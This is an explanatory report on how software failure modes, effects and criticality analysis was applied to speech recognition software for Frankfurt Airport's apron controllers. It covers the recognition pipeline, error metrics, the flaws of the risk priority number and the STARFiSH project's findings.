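# Safety analysis of speech recognition software in air traffic control with software failure modes, effects and criticality analysis

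## What does speech software do in an air traffic control room?

Speech recognition software in air traffic control converts what a controller tells pilots over the radio into commands that a computer can store and use. Its main purpose is to enter many of the instructions that controllers would otherwise have to enter by mouse or keyboard. Controllers and warning systems rely on these entries, so anyone who wants to put the software into service has to work out what happens when it gets an instruction wrong. Software failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (SFMECA) is one method for doing this. A team lists the ways the software can fail, traces each failure to its effect on traffic and scores it. The German research project STARFiSH applied the method to speech software for ground traffic at Frankfurt Airport and ran its final trials in the airport's training simulator in the summer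 of 2022.

### Who speaks to whom

Controllers divide the work by area. En-route controllers look after aircraft in cruise, approach controllers guide arrivals down towards the airport, and tower controllers decide who may use the runways. Apron controllers direct aircraft between the parking stands and the taxiways. Frankfurt usually has three apron positions for guiding aircraft, named East, Center and West, which work in English, according to *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Kleinert, Ohneiser and colleagues, 2023). Other staff direct tugs and follow-me cars in German, on separate frequencies.

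Controllers and pilots identify a flight on the radio by its callsign. *A mutual understanding*, a magazine article from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which developed much of this software, gives a typical call. The controller addresses "Speedbird two zero zero zero" (a British Airways flight), gives the pilot a speed of 180 knots until four miles from landing, and then sends the flight to the tower on frequency 118.700. The pilot repeats the speed and frequency, ending with the callsign. The controller checks this repetition, called the readback, against the original instructions. Pilots also start conversations. A crew must call before it crosses into the airspace of another control unit or sector, as García, Albarrán and colleagues (2023) explain in *Automatic Flight Callsign Identification on a Controller Working Position*.

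In this field, a command is one instruction from such a call. It consists of a callsign, a type (taxi, turn, hold), usually a value, and sometimes a condition. One call often contains several commands.

### Why controllers enter what they have already said

For decades controllers wrote each clearance on a paper flight strip. Helmke, Ohneiser and colleagues (2017) point out in *Increasing ATM Efficiency with Assistant Based Speech Recognition* that computers cannot read these strips. Control centres have therefore moved to electronic strips or to radar labels, the data blocks beside each aircraft on the radar screen. Austria's area control centre stopped using paper strips in February 2013, and the terminal units had followed by the end of November 2015. After the switch, controllers had to enter each altitude or heading with one or more mouse clicks at a precise spot on the screen, and in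 the first months some had trouble keeping up when traffic was dense.

On the ground, the need for digital records of clearances comes from the advanced surface movement guidance and control system (A-SMGCS), which merges radar, satellite positions, cameras and flight plans into one picture of the airport. A modern A-SMGCS can also warn of conflicts or switch the red stop bars on a taxiway, but only if it has the routes and clearances that pilots have received. Kleinert, Shetty and colleagues (2022) note in *Apron Controller Support by Integration of Automatic Speech Recognition* that a 2021 European regulation requires complex airports to install systems that can monitor clearances. According to DLR, apron controllers at Frankfurt would have to enter every spoken taxi clearance by hand from 2024.

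Both papers on the Frankfurt software put manual input at up to one third of controllers' working time. The figure comes from a simulation of the Düsseldorf approach in November and December 2015, with eight German and Austrian controllers, which Helmke, Ohneiser and colleagues (2016) first reported in *Reducing Controller Workload with Automatic Speech Recognition*. With only a mouse, the controllers spent "30% of their total time (20 of 60 minutes)" on entering and confirming values, according to the 2017 paper by Helmke and colleagues, although 20 of 60 minutes is 33%. With speech support, the share fell to about 10%. The mouse-only share was above one third in a second scenario with heavier traffic, so one third is not an upper limit. The study did not cover apron control, where entering a taxi route takes different clicks from entering a heading, so for aprons the figure is best read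 as a sign that the burden is large.

### Three uses

The least demanding application is highlighting. The software recognizes the spoken callsign and marks that aircraft on the controller's screen so the controller can find it quickly. García and colleagues studied this in a real-time simulation and on recordings from live operations. *Early Callsign Highlighting using Automatic Speech Recognition* reports that recognition takes less than a second after the callsign is spoken. A mistake highlights the wrong aircraft, or none, but does not enter a false instruction into the system.

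To fill in radar labels, the software must also get the instruction right. In the Düsseldorf trials, each label had five cells, for altitude, speed, direction, rate of climb or descent, and everything else. Without speech support, the controller opened a menu in a cell and chose a value, which appeared in yellow and turned white when the controller clicked a green check mark. With speech support, the yellow value appeared automatically and the controller only had to confirm or correct it. Helmke and colleagues made one change during the trials that matters for safety. In the preliminary trials, the system discarded any value that the controller had not confirmed within 20 seconds. Most controllers found this a nuisance because errors were rare, and in the main trials the system accepted unconfirmed values after 20 seconds instead.

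At Frankfurt, speech software enters taxi instructions into a surface movement system. A command may be a route over several taxiways, an order to stop short of a junction, or an order to let another aircraft pass first, and the system has to fit each one to the traffic on the ground. Other applications include detecting faulty readbacks, which Iceland's air navigation service demonstrated in its Reykjavik control room in 2022.

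The Frankfurt work has since moved towards a product. DLR licensed its speech understanding to the Heidelberg company EML Speech Technology, and SESAR JU, the European Union's research partnership for air traffic management, named Frankfurt's apron controllers as the first planned users. alfatraining's *Project of the alfa group of companies with the German Aerospace Center* (2026), a vendor's statement about its own group, says that software combining EML's recogniser with DLR's understanding module has been on the market since 2026 and that an unnamed major German airport is among the first customers.

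### From sound to screen at Frankfurt

Four partners built the system the project tested. The Swiss research institute Idiap supplied the speech recogniser, and DLR supplied the speech understanding. The Freiburg company ATRiCS supplied the surface movement system, a commercial product called TowerPad. The airport operator Fraport supplied the controllers and the simulator.

The software first has to detect when a call starts and ends. The push-to-talk button that a controller presses to transmit would show this, but for technical reasons the project had no access to it, so the software had to rely on the sound alone. It used five ready-made rules from Kaldi, a widely used speech recognition toolkit, based on how long a silence has lasted and how probable it is that the sentence is complete. If a controller pauses to think, these rules can split the call in two, leaving the second piece without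 a callsign. Kleinert, Shetty and colleagues added a step that joins pieces that seem to belong together, which partly fixed the problem.

Speech recognition converts the call into a sequence of words, starting while the controller is still talking and updating the result as more words arrive. The recogniser combines a neural network of about 31 million parameters, which scores the sounds, with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that links sounds into words. A language model adds the probability of each word given the two before it. The developers trained these models on general data and then on 19 hours of speech (14,567 calls) from the Frankfurt simulator. An earlier version of the recogniser produced draft transcripts, and a Fraport expert who knew the airport corrected them.

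Callsign prediction runs alongside speech recognition. Radar shows which aircraft are at the airport, but most are parked and their pilots will not be on the radio soon. Flight plan data narrow the list by showing which controller is responsible for each flight, when it should start its engines, when it landed or took off, and when it reached its stand. The recogniser then favours word sequences that belong to the remaining callsigns. The next module uses the same list. It writes out each expected callsign in the ways a controller might say it and picks the one closest to the recognised words, measured by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of substitutions, deletions and insertions that turns one sequence into the other. Fuller versions also predict likely instructions, and SESAR JU's *Tower controllers reduce workload with enhanced speech recognition* describes predictors that learn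 from past traffic and speech. The Frankfurt system predicted only callsigns.

Speech understanding turns the words into commands. Controllers phrase the same order in many ways, so the commands need an agreed notation. In 2018, 22 partners from 15 European countries, led by DLR, agreed on a set of rules for this, known as an ontology. For example, a controller may tell Lufthansa 07T in full to taxi via taxiways N8 and N to stand V158, or may leave out the airline's name and the words "taxi" and "stand". Either way, the output is the same two commands, DLH07T TAXI VIA N8 N and DLH07T TAXI TO V158. Commands can also include conditions. DLH3CF GIVE_WAY DLH A320 RIGHT WHEN AT N8 means that the pilot, on reaching taxiway N8, must let a Lufthansa A320 from the right go first. If a call contains no command, or the module finds none, the output is NO_CONCEPT.

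Programmers wrote this module's rules by hand, including some that remove improbable combinations of commands. An aircraft can't taxi to two destinations, so if one call yields two TAXI TO commands, the module drops both, even though one may be right. It also drops both a left turn and a right turn if nothing comes between them. If PUSHBACK and TAXI TO appear together, it drops only TAXI TO, which experience shows is usually the mistake. These rules catch errors that someone anticipated. The developers also attached confidence scores to the commands to catch the rest.

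The surface movement system then interprets what it receives, again with hand-written rules. It checks whether the position that sent the command is responsible for the flight. It discards commands that don't fit the traffic situation, such as a taxi route to a runway for an aircraft that has just landed. It briefly holds back a TAXI TO command because a TAXI VIA in the same call may change the route. It also fills in what the controller left unsaid. A pilot looking out of the window can easily identify "the A320 from the right", but the computer has to search the upcoming crossings for the A320 that fits best. If a command fails a check, the controller gets a message, but it cannot give the cause because the system can't yet distinguish a controller's slip of the tongue from a recognition error.

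Commands that pass the checks appear on the screen, mostly with the same symbols as manual entries. An early version also listed every recognised command in a table, but the developers removed it from the controllers' screens because the controllers found it distracting. If something is wrong or missing, the controller corrects it by hand. For a taxi route, this means entering the correct route over the wrong one, because an "undo" would be ambiguous. Training on data directly shaped only the recogniser, and indirectly the detection of pauses, which depends on what the recogniser classifies as silence. People wrote the rest of the chain as explicit rules and adjusted them to the recordings as the project went on.

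Kleinert, Ohneiser and colleagues follow one call, involving Lufthansa 422 (DLH422), through this whole process. The recogniser gets three words wrong.

| Spoken | Recognised | Extracted for DLH422 |
|---|---|---|
| lufthansa four two two | lufthansa four **to** two | (callsign) |
| good morning | good morning | GREETING |
| behind opposite air france three twenty one | behind opposite air **frans** three twenty one | GIVE_WAY AFR A321 OPPOSITE |
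| continue | continue | CONTINUE TAXI |
| november eight lima | november eight lima | TAXI VIA N8 L |
| hold short lima six | **holding** short lima six | HOLD_SHORT L6 |

The software recovers every command despite the transcription errors. For example, it can match "four to two" to DLH422, which is on the list of expected callsigns and differs by one substitution. The surface movement system ignores the greeting. It looks for an Air France A321 coming the other way, identifies it as AFR2AD, and draws a give-way symbol between the two aircraft. It holds the instruction to continue until AFR2AD has passed. The controller sees DLH422 highlighted, with its route along taxiways N8 and L and a stop before L6, and can accept, reject or change any of it.

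### How researchers count the errors

The word error rate measures the recogniser alone. Take the Levenshtein distance between the recognised words and a correct transcript, and divide it by the length of the transcript:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words the controller spoke. The call to DLH422 has 21 words and three substitutions, so its word error rate is about 14%, but every command is correct. A call can just as easily have a low word error rate and a wrong command. In DLR's example, one misheard digit in "heading two six zero" turns west into north, while losing "good morning" does not change any command. A low word error rate is therefore a good sign, but meeting a threshold for it does not make a system safe.

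For commands there are three rates, all with the same denominator, the number of commands that the controller actually gave. Human experts establish that number by annotating the recordings. The recognition rate is the share that the software extracted correctly, and a command counts only if callsign, type, value, condition and every other element are right. The error rate is the number of wrongly extracted commands over the number given. The rejection rate is the share of given commands that the software did not extract or threw away. Kleinert, Ohneiser and colleagues illustrate them with calls to a Lufthansa, an Austrian and an Air China flight:

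| Command given | Command extracted | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| DLH695 TURN RIGHT | DLH695 TURN LEFT | error |
| DLH695 TAXI VIA N10 N | DLH695 TAXI VIA N10 N | recognition |
| none | DLH695 TAXI TO V162 | error |
| AUA1F PUSHBACK | AUA1F NO_CONCEPT | rejection |
| CCA644 NO_CONCEPT | CCA644 NO_CONCEPT | recognition |

The controller gave four commands. The software recognized two correctly (50%), missed one (25%) and made two errors (50%). The rates add up to 125% because one error is a taxi instruction to V162 that the controller never gave, so it is not among the four commands. In the last row, a call without any command is counted as if it contained one, and extracting no command from it counts as a correct recognition.

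Callsigns have their own recognition, error and rejection rates, and each callsign normally counts once per call. In the example, all three callsigns are right, so the callsign recognition rate is 100% even though half of the commands were not recognized correctly. Lowering the error rate tends to raise the rejection rate, and vice versa. A developer can reach an error rate of zero by discarding every command, but the system then does nothing. Each of the hand-written rules above makes a smaller trade-off of this kind.

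### The pilot hears the voice

None of these errors reaches the cockpit directly. The pilot hears the controller over the radio, reads the instruction back and follows it, while the software copies the call into the system. Kleinert, Shetty and colleagues observe that if the software misses a pushback command, the screen does not flag the aircraft as pushing back, but the aircraft still pushes back a few seconds later. In DLR's example of the misheard heading, a pilot who heard "two six zero" would fly west and only the entry in the system would point north, although the article describes the aircraft itself as flying north.

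An error can therefore cause harm only by making the system's record differ from what the aircraft is doing. A controller may then plan around a false route, or an automatic function may act on one. In most of the simulator trial runs, however, the recognised commands also went to the people playing the pilots, and the software moved the simulated aircraft by itself unless they stepped in. A wrong command could then send an aircraft the wrong way. One controller remarked afterwards that a real pilot would not have flown that way.

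## How does failure modes, effects and criticality analysis work for software?

Software failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (SFMECA) grew out of failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a hardware method that works upwards from the parts of a system. FMECA also ranks the failures by criticality, and SFMECA applies it to software. A NASA training text on SFMECA builds on MIL-STD-1629, an American military standard whose revision A dates from November 1980. FMECA itself is older. Abdulkhaleq writes in a book on safety analysis that it originated more than 50 years ago, before computers were common in engineered systems.

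### Software does not wear out

Pumps and valves age, wear and crack, and engineers who have used similar parts know how they usually fail and roughly how often. Software doesn't wear out; according to NASA, it "is either functional or already broken", though nobody may have noticed the fault yet.

ECSS's *Software dependability and safety* (2012), a handbook for European space projects, describes how such a defect can cause a failure. Someone makes a mistake in the requirements, design or code, which leaves a fault in the program. Under particular circumstances the fault produces an error, a difference between the expected value or action and the actual one. The error can then make the system fail. The fault is there from the start, but the circumstances that trigger it are so hard to predict that the failures look random.

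An unforeseen input is often enough to make software fail, even if the program has not changed. NASA gives the example of a program that collects data from 40 sources in turn. If a partial breakdown or maintenance leaves only 20 sources, each gets its turn twice as often, and new data may overwrite old data before the program has processed them.

A backup unit can help when hardware fails at random, but a backup running the same software contains the same faults, as the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996 showed. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Guide to Reusable Launch and Reentry Vehicle Software and Computing System Safety* (2006) recounts how the rocket's inertial reference system, which supplied flight data to the on-board computer, reused software from Ariane 4. An unexpected horizontal velocity caused a number to overflow in a function that Ariane 5 did not need. The developers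 had expected only random hardware failures and had provided a backup unit. It shut down from the same cause at almost the same moment as the main unit, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the launch.

### From functions to failure modes

The team first describes the system and its boundaries, then divides the software into functions or modules. It can do this at any level, from the requirements down to single variables in the code. The FAA notes that the lowest levels yield the most information and take the most work. The timing is also a compromise because, as NASA points out, the team must partly guess what the parts will be if it starts early in a project. Late in a project, the team knows the parts but may find it too expensive to change them.

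NASA also recommends writing down ground rules before the work starts, such as what counts as a failure and how many simultaneous failures the team will consider. These rules can decide the result. For example, one of NASA's sample rules excludes failure modes caused by human error. For speech software in a control room, that would exclude failures caused by a controller saying the wrong callsign.

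The team lists failure modes for each function. ECSS asks for at least three: the software does not perform the function, performs it wrongly, or performs it at the wrong time. The Frankfurt team sorted its cases into four categories, which the following table illustrates with examples from rockets, buildings and data networks.

| Category | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The function does nothing or does the wrong thing | A shutdown routine sends no signal to close a fuel valve |
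| Timing | The action comes too early or too late | A ventilation fan starts while the large dampers in its ducts are still opening |
| Sequencing | Actions come in the wrong order | The program starts the fan first and opens the dampers afterwards |
| Data and error handling | A value is missing, wrong or out of range, or the program has no suitable response to it | New readings overwrite old ones before the program has used them |

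*Incorporating software failure in risk analysis* provides a longer list of 29 failure modes, identified from a functional view of software, and applies them in a case study. It separates each failure mode from its cause and effect, which teams can easily confuse. For example, "missing data" may cause a failure in one module and result from a failure in another. NASA instead uses two tables, one for faulty data and one for faulty events, and sorts the events into halts, omissions, incorrect actions, and actions at the wrong time or in the wrong order.

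ECSS also distinguishes permanent errors from transient ones. A permanent error, such as a division by zero, returns whenever the same calculation runs. A transient error, such as an overload, may disappear when someone restarts the software, which makes its cause harder to find. Because the remedies can differ, ECSS calls for a separate analysis of each type.

### Causes and effects

The team next looks for the root causes of each failure mode. The FAA groups possible causes under calculation, data, interfaces, logic, environment and hardware. "Environment" means the tools and the underlying software, such as an operating system whose update triggers a bug. Developers use the causes to decide what to fix and what to test, so each cause should be specific. "Wrong output" is too vague, whereas developers can work out both a repair and a test case from "no routine for a missing sensor value".

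Neufelder's book on software FMEA concentrates on this step. ECSS's *Software dependability and safety* (2017), the revision of the European handbook, refers readers to the book because it takes failure modes one at a time and systematically proposes possible causes for each, at different levels of software development. ECSS cautions that some of the book's concepts may not fit the European space standards.

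Then the team traces the effects. NASA separates the effect on the component, the effect on the part of the system around it, and the end effect on the whole system. Many errors don't spread far because a well-designed program catches them.

Software suppliers often can't determine the end effect of a failure, because they may not know which safeguards the customer has built around their program. Under ECSS, if a failure stays inside the program, the supplier records only the local effect. If it matches a dangerous system failure that the customer has already named, the supplier enters that failure as the end effect. Otherwise the supplier writes "Propagates through interfaces" and hands the case to the customer. A similar problem could arise at Frankfurt, where different partners supplied the recogniser, the speech understanding and the surface movement system. A specialist in speech recognition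 can tell that the software has output a wrong taxi route, but somebody who knows the apron has to judge the consequences.

### One row of a worksheet

The team records each failure mode and its cause in a worksheet. The row below comes from the FAA's worksheet for a hypothetical rocket. It is shortened, and each column of the worksheet appears as a line. The FAA does not score its rows, so the last three lines are invented to show how a team might score them.

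| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | CV-1 |
| Function | Command the main fuel and oxidizer valves to close when limits are exceeded |
| Failure mode | The function does not work, or stops before it has finished |
| Possible causes | Data out of range; missing or incorrect call between procedures; no error-handling routine |
| Local effect | No signal reaches the valve actuators |
| System effect | The valves stay open and thrust continues; the rocket may leave its operating area or be lost |
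| Mitigation | A separate program checks that the function has finished; the crew has a manual shutdown procedure |
| Scores before mitigation | Severity 9, occurrence 2, detection 6 |
| Scores after mitigation | Severity 9, occurrence 2, detection 3 |
| Risk priority number | 108 before, 54 after |

In this example the mitigation makes the failure easier to notice, but the severity stays at 9 because an open valve is as dangerous as before. Other measures lower the occurrence score, for instance by removing a cause from the code. A design change can lower the severity, for example by adding a second valve that can stop the fuel on its own.

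The team then analyses the changed system again, since corrections often introduce new errors. For example, one row of the FAA's worksheet lists a watchdog timer, a device that restarts the main computer when it stops responding, as a proposed correction. The next row covers failure of the timer itself, for instance through loss of power, and lists a separate power source as the proposed correction.

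Because the analysis works row by row, it tends to neglect multiple failures. ECSS names this as a main disadvantage of the method, along with tedium and the need for people who understand reliability, software and the operation of the system. The loss of the Soviet Mars probe Phobos 1 in 1988 illustrates the kind of combination that a single row may miss. According to the FAA, a ground operator left one letter out of a series of commands, and the computer started a test sequence that switched off the thrusters controlling the probe's orientation. Someone had also turned off the error checking during the transfer. Either event alone might have done no harm. NASA does list multiple failures among the uses of the method, and its sample ground rules accept two simultaneous component failures as credible where the consequences would be catastrophic. But the number of combinations grows quickly,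 and a worksheet has no natural place to record them.

Fault tree analysis handles combinations better. It starts from an unwanted event, such as an engine that does not shut down, and works backwards through the causes, connecting them with "and" and "or" gates. Its weakness is that it covers only unwanted events someone has already thought of. If a project uses both methods, ECSS recommends doing the failure mode analysis first, because it can uncover system failures nobody had listed, and its results then feed into the fault trees.

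### The risk priority number

The risk priority number (RPN) in the example is the product of three scores:

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

S stands for the severity of the effect, O for how likely the failure is to occur, and D for detection. Each score runs from 1 to 10, so the RPN lies between 1 and 1,000. A high detection score means that the failure is hard to detect, so a hidden failure receives a larger RPN than an obvious one with the same severity and occurrence. The Frankfurt team scored each criterion in ten steps and defined detection as noticing the error in time.

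One objection to the RPN is that it multiplies scores that are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying the scores treats it as if it were. The distortion can be large. If each step on the occurrence scale stands for a tenfold rise in frequency, a failure with a score of 6 happens 10,000 times as often as one with a score of 2, but with the other scores equal, its RPN is only three times as high.

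Very different failures can also have the same RPN. After mitigation, the rocket's valve has an RPN of 9 × 2 × 3 = 54, and a frequent nuisance with a severity of 3 can have 3 × 6 × 3 = 54. Improving detection by one point lowers either RPN by 18, so a team going by RPN alone has no reason to start with the valve. Twenty-four combinations of scores give an RPN of 120, including 10 × 3 × 4, which has the worst possible severity, and 2 × 6 × 10, which has almost the mildest.

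The number is less precise than its range of 1 to 1,000 suggests. Only 120 distinct values can occur, because many products coincide and none can have a prime factor larger than 7. No value lies between 900 and 1,000, so a gap of 100 points at the top of the range may reflect one step in a single score.

These defects do limited harm if a team uses the RPN only to decide what to discuss first. NASA describes the ranking of severity and risk as professional judgement and best guesses rather than exact science, and a rough order of work can tolerate a few ties. The defects matter more if the team uses a fixed threshold. A team that acts only on values above 100 will ignore a failure scored 10 × 3 × 3 = 90, which could kill people, but address one scored 4 × 5 × 6 = 120. The Frankfurt analysis used the RPN for more than ordering discussion, since a sufficiently high value was to trigger mitigation.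 *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* calls SFMECA a proven instrument but acknowledges specific shortcomings, for which other researchers have suggested amendments.

The simplest amendment is to consider severity first. The team examines every failure mode with a very high severity, whatever its RPN, and uses the other scores only to order the rest. In 2019, a joint handbook of the American and German car industry associations went further and replaced the RPN with an action-priority table. The team uses its three scores to look up a high, medium or low priority, with most weight on severity. The table avoids multiplying ranks, and people can see and dispute individual entries. The 2018 edition of IEC 60812, the international standard for FMEA, keeps the RPN but describes alternative ways of calculating it, along with a method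 that places failures in a criticality matrix. All of these methods still depend on the experts' scores, so they can't correct for a team that underestimates how often a failure occurs.

The German association's more recent guide to software-based vehicle systems, VDA (2025), lists a separate variant of FMEA for monitoring and system response. The distinction matters because detection in a factory usually means finding a defect before the product reaches the customer, while for speech software in use it means that a controller or a program detects a wrong entry in time to correct it. The detection score therefore depends partly on how much attention the controller can spare.

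### Why the European space handbook dropped the C

ECSS called the software method SFMECA in 2012 but renamed it SFMEA in 2017, explaining that "criticality" had two meanings. In hardware FMECA, criticality describes a failure mode and combines its severity with its probability, whereas in the European space standards for software, it describes a software component and depends only on the severity of the consequences. The 2017 edition therefore uses "severity" for failure modes and keeps "criticality" for components, with each component's category determined by its worst failure mode.

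The 2012 edition, under the old name, gave nearly the same advice on probability, recommending that software failure modes receive no probability score. ECSS argues that no mature model can estimate the probability of a software failure with an acceptable margin of error, especially for custom-made programs. Existing models rest on assumptions that most of this software does not meet. The FAA likewise says that a software FMEA usually considers only severity. NASA, however, does rate likelihood, using four grades from probable to improbable.

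An RPN for software therefore includes a score that ECSS advises against. This objection is weaker for speech recognition than for most programs, because researchers can count how many commands the software gets wrong in recorded calls, whereas nobody can count how often an undiscovered coding fault will cause an error. The count supports an occurrence score for the speakers, phrases and traffic in the recordings. It is little help in scoring a fault in the program that links the speech software to the surface movement system, or errors on a kind of call that the recordings lack.

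Under ECSS, the team analysing a whole space system rates severity as if existing safeguards were absent. For software, the supplier passes its results to the people responsible for the whole system, who then take the safeguards into account. For speech software, the ratings with and without safeguards could differ widely, because the controller's correction is a safeguard.

### Where the method fits in EUROCONTROL's methodology

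*Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* states that the Frankfurt team followed the Safety Assessment Methodology of EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air traffic management. It places SFMECA "at the core of" the part that deals with functional hazards, but EUROCONTROL's own documents give SFMECA a less central role.

The methodology has three steps. EUROCONTROL describes it as an iterative process that runs through the whole life of a system. First, a functional hazard assessment identifies what happens to traffic when a function fails and how severe the worst credible effect is. It then sets safety objectives, which limit how often the failure may occur. Next, a preliminary system safety assessment examines whether the planned design can meet those objectives. EUROCONTROL's *PSSA*, a set of checks for this step, lists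 five tasks: work out how each sub-function contributes to safety, evaluate the architecture, apply ways of reducing risk, divide the objectives into requirements for individual elements, and balance those requirements against each other. Finally, a system safety assessment gathers evidence that the system as built and operated is safe enough.

EUROCONTROL released its material on functional hazards in 2000 and the first complete set of three steps in 2004, according to the edition history in its *Air Navigation System Safety Assessment Methodology* (2006). The 2006 edition added guidance and examples but left the three steps unchanged. EUROCONTROL's *SAM Content* places the steps at the top level of the documentation and particular techniques on the level below, as guidance. The *Safety Techniques Survey*, part of that guidance, draws on a collection of more than 500 techniques that might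 support the methodology. EUROCONTROL's *Safety Methods Survey* (2003) evaluated FMECA along with fault trees, event trees and other techniques. A team could carry out a functional hazard assessment without FMECA.

Other aviation guidance treats it similarly. The UK CAA's *Guidance on the Conduct of Hazard Identification, Risk Assessment* (2010) covers FMECA, event trees, and hazard and operability studies, in which a group works through possible deviations from normal operation. Guidance on the website of EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists FMEA, brainstorming and checklists as tools for identifying hazards. The Frankfurt team therefore had good grounds for using such a method to search for hazards, although "core" is too strong a word for it.

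The level at which people work may explain the wording. *Functional Hazard Assessment* (2015), a EUROCONTROL text that Kosovo's aviation authority reissued, says that ideally one assessment would cover the whole air navigation service, and requirements for the sub-systems would follow in the second step. In practice, it says, teams generally assess functional hazards one sub-system at a time. At that level, a functional hazard assessment of speech software and an SFMECA of it involve very similar questions about the same functions.

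However, SFMECA and functional hazard assessment treat frequency differently. In SFMECA, the team estimates how often a failure will occur and enters the estimate as a score. A functional hazard assessment sets a limit on how often the failure may occur, and later steps must show that the system stays within it. An RPN cannot replace that limit, because a value such as 54 has no unit like failures per flight hour and so cannot be compared with a safety objective.

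## What did the analysis at Frankfurt Airport find?

The Frankfurt team found no failure with a risk priority number (RPN) high enough to require a countermeasure. The team had expected to find such failures and had already planned a safeguard for them. The German research ministry funded the project, STARFiSH (Safety and Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition). Idiap's part ran from October 2020 to September 2022, according to its project page, *STARFISH*.

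The partners developed the system in four rounds. In each round they set requirements, wrote and tested software, tried it with users in Fraport's simulator, and drew new requirements from the results. Over the project, 30 users took part on 29 days. The team concentrated on safety in the third round and ran the large simulator trial at the end of the project.

### The original plan

A new air traffic control system must undergo a thorough safety assessment before it goes into operation. The team saw no approved way to test and verify software that contains a trained neural network. *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* describes how they planned to get around this by ensuring that any output that could endanger traffic would have no effect until the controller approved it. The controller would check the safety of each command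 during operation, so nobody would have to prove in advance that the network made no dangerous mistakes.

However, approving commands takes effort, which the software was meant to save. The team therefore wanted to ask for approval only where a mistake could be dangerous. Before the project started, it sketched what it later called a "naïve" scheme, which sorted commands by safety criticality and recognition quality. The speech understanding module could provide information on quality, but the team needed a safety analysis to find out which commands were critical.

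### From requirements to scores

The team began with the functional requirements, which list what the software had to do, and grouped them by feature. It then filtered them by three criteria: how critical the function was for safety, how critical it was for the controller's work, and how likely the developers were to make a mistake programming it. The second criterion brings in functions whose failure would make the controller's job harder without endangering anyone.

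A team of experts examined the functions under analysis for failure modes in four categories: functionality, timing, sequencing, and data and error handling. The team checked each failure mode against 26 common root causes and added errors specific to the function. The article gives one example of a specific error, "misdetection of callsign under own jurisdiction", which means that the software picks the wrong flight from those the controller is responsible for. One of the system's main checks is that the surface movement system rejects a command if the flight belongs to another controller's position. This check can't catch the error because the wrongly chosen flight belongs to the controller's own position.

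The experts then scored each combination of failure mode and cause and calculated its RPN. If the RPN was high enough, the planned countermeasure was to let the controller decide on the command before the system executed it.

If the controller gives Lufthansa 422 a taxi route and the software assigns it to another Lufthansa flight nearby, the screen shows a false route for that flight and no new route for Lufthansa 422. The wrong aircraft also lights up, so the controller has a good chance of noticing. A team might score this failure 4 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 3 for detection, giving an RPN of 36. These scores are invented, since the project published none.

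### Why no command needed approval

According to the article, no error case led to "an increased or unacceptable risk". In their discussion, the authors make the narrower claim that no RPN made a countermeasure mandatory. The narrower claim is safer to rely on, because an RPN below a threshold does not by itself make a risk acceptable.

The paper attributes the result to two features of the setting. Apron controllers are not responsible for runways, where wrong decisions have the worst effects and higher speeds leave less time to notice an error. The project's surface movement system also had no automatic alerts, so a wrong entry could not set off a false alarm and distract the controller.

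The absence of runways keeps the severity score low and improves the detection score, and the absence of alerts removes one way an error can cause harm. Neither affects how often the software makes mistakes. By the authors' own explanation, the favourable result therefore depends mainly on where the software was used and what the surface movement system did with its output. If the misassigned route in the example above led onto a runway, a team might raise severity to 9 and detection to 6. The RPN would then rise from 36 to 162, even though the software's accuracy had not changed.

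The authors draw the same conclusion, and they expect that an environment with runways or alerts would produce different results and pose additional challenges for usability and safety. Kleinert and colleagues explain in a footnote to their 2022 paper that the team left alerts out to match the system that Fraport's controllers knew at the time. Monitoring is a major reason for entering clearances digitally, so the analysis covered an unusually undemanding use of those entries.

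Because of this result, the team dropped the approval step. The system executed every command that passed its plausibility checks. Only the handover of a flight to another position, which the team considered the most critical command, always came with an undo button. If a controller was not paying attention, a wrong but plausible command would therefore take effect at once and stay in effect until someone corrected it, whereas under the original plan a critical command would have waited until the controller looked at it.

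### The missing worksheet

The article doesn't include the worksheet, the scores, the RPN threshold or the number of failure modes, and it doesn't name the members of the expert team. Readers therefore can't tell how close the highest RPN came to the threshold. If the threshold was 120, a highest RPN of 40 would leave a comfortable margin, but with a highest RPN of 112, one more point on a single score could have reversed the result. Readers also can't tell whether a failure with very severe effects stayed below the threshold because the experts considered it rare and easy to notice. Without the worksheet, they can't redo the analysis for an airport with alerts.

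The article also does not make clear where the occurrence scores came from. The team focused on safety in the third round, before it had the recognition error counts from the final trial. Unless it revised the scores afterwards, they were based on earlier, less accurate versions of the software or on the experts' judgement. Scores based on earlier versions would probably have been too pessimistic, which would make the favourable result more convincing.

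All eight authors work for DLR, ATRiCS or Fraport, which helped to build and test the system. They declare no conflict of interest and say the funders had no role in the study. Developers and users normally take part in a hazard analysis because they know the system best, but the authors mention no independent review of the scores. The journal *Aerospace* peer-reviewed *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, but the referees couldn't check any scores left out of the manuscript.

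German research projects funded by a ministry normally end with a final report, which could contain more detail. *Veröffentlichungen*, Ostfalia's list of co-author Hartmut Helmke's publications up to 2023, includes an internal DLR report on annotating the commands of Frankfurt's apron controllers, but no final report on STARFiSH and no later safety analysis of the same system. One of the other partners may have written one. Pinska-Chauvin, Helmke and colleagues carried out a separate assessment for air traffic control centres, published as *Ensuring Safety for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Automatic Speech Recognition in Air Traffic Control Environment* (2023).

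The lack of detail matters in practice because, in May 2023, DLR expected the software to support controllers in Frankfurt's real control room "from 2026 at the latest". A safety case for that step would need the scores and an account of how the operational system differs from the simulator.

### Risks beyond the single wrong command

The team also considered how automation can reduce safety even if no single error is dangerous. Frequent small errors can disrupt the controller's work. A controller may miss what the system has done on its own, be unable to override it, or trust it too much and stop checking its output.

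Controllers experienced the first of these problems in the early rounds, when the software made many more mistakes. One complained that having to check after every call whether everything was correct left less freedom in timing. If the callsign did not light up as expected, the controller started wondering why. Such complaints stopped once most commands worked.

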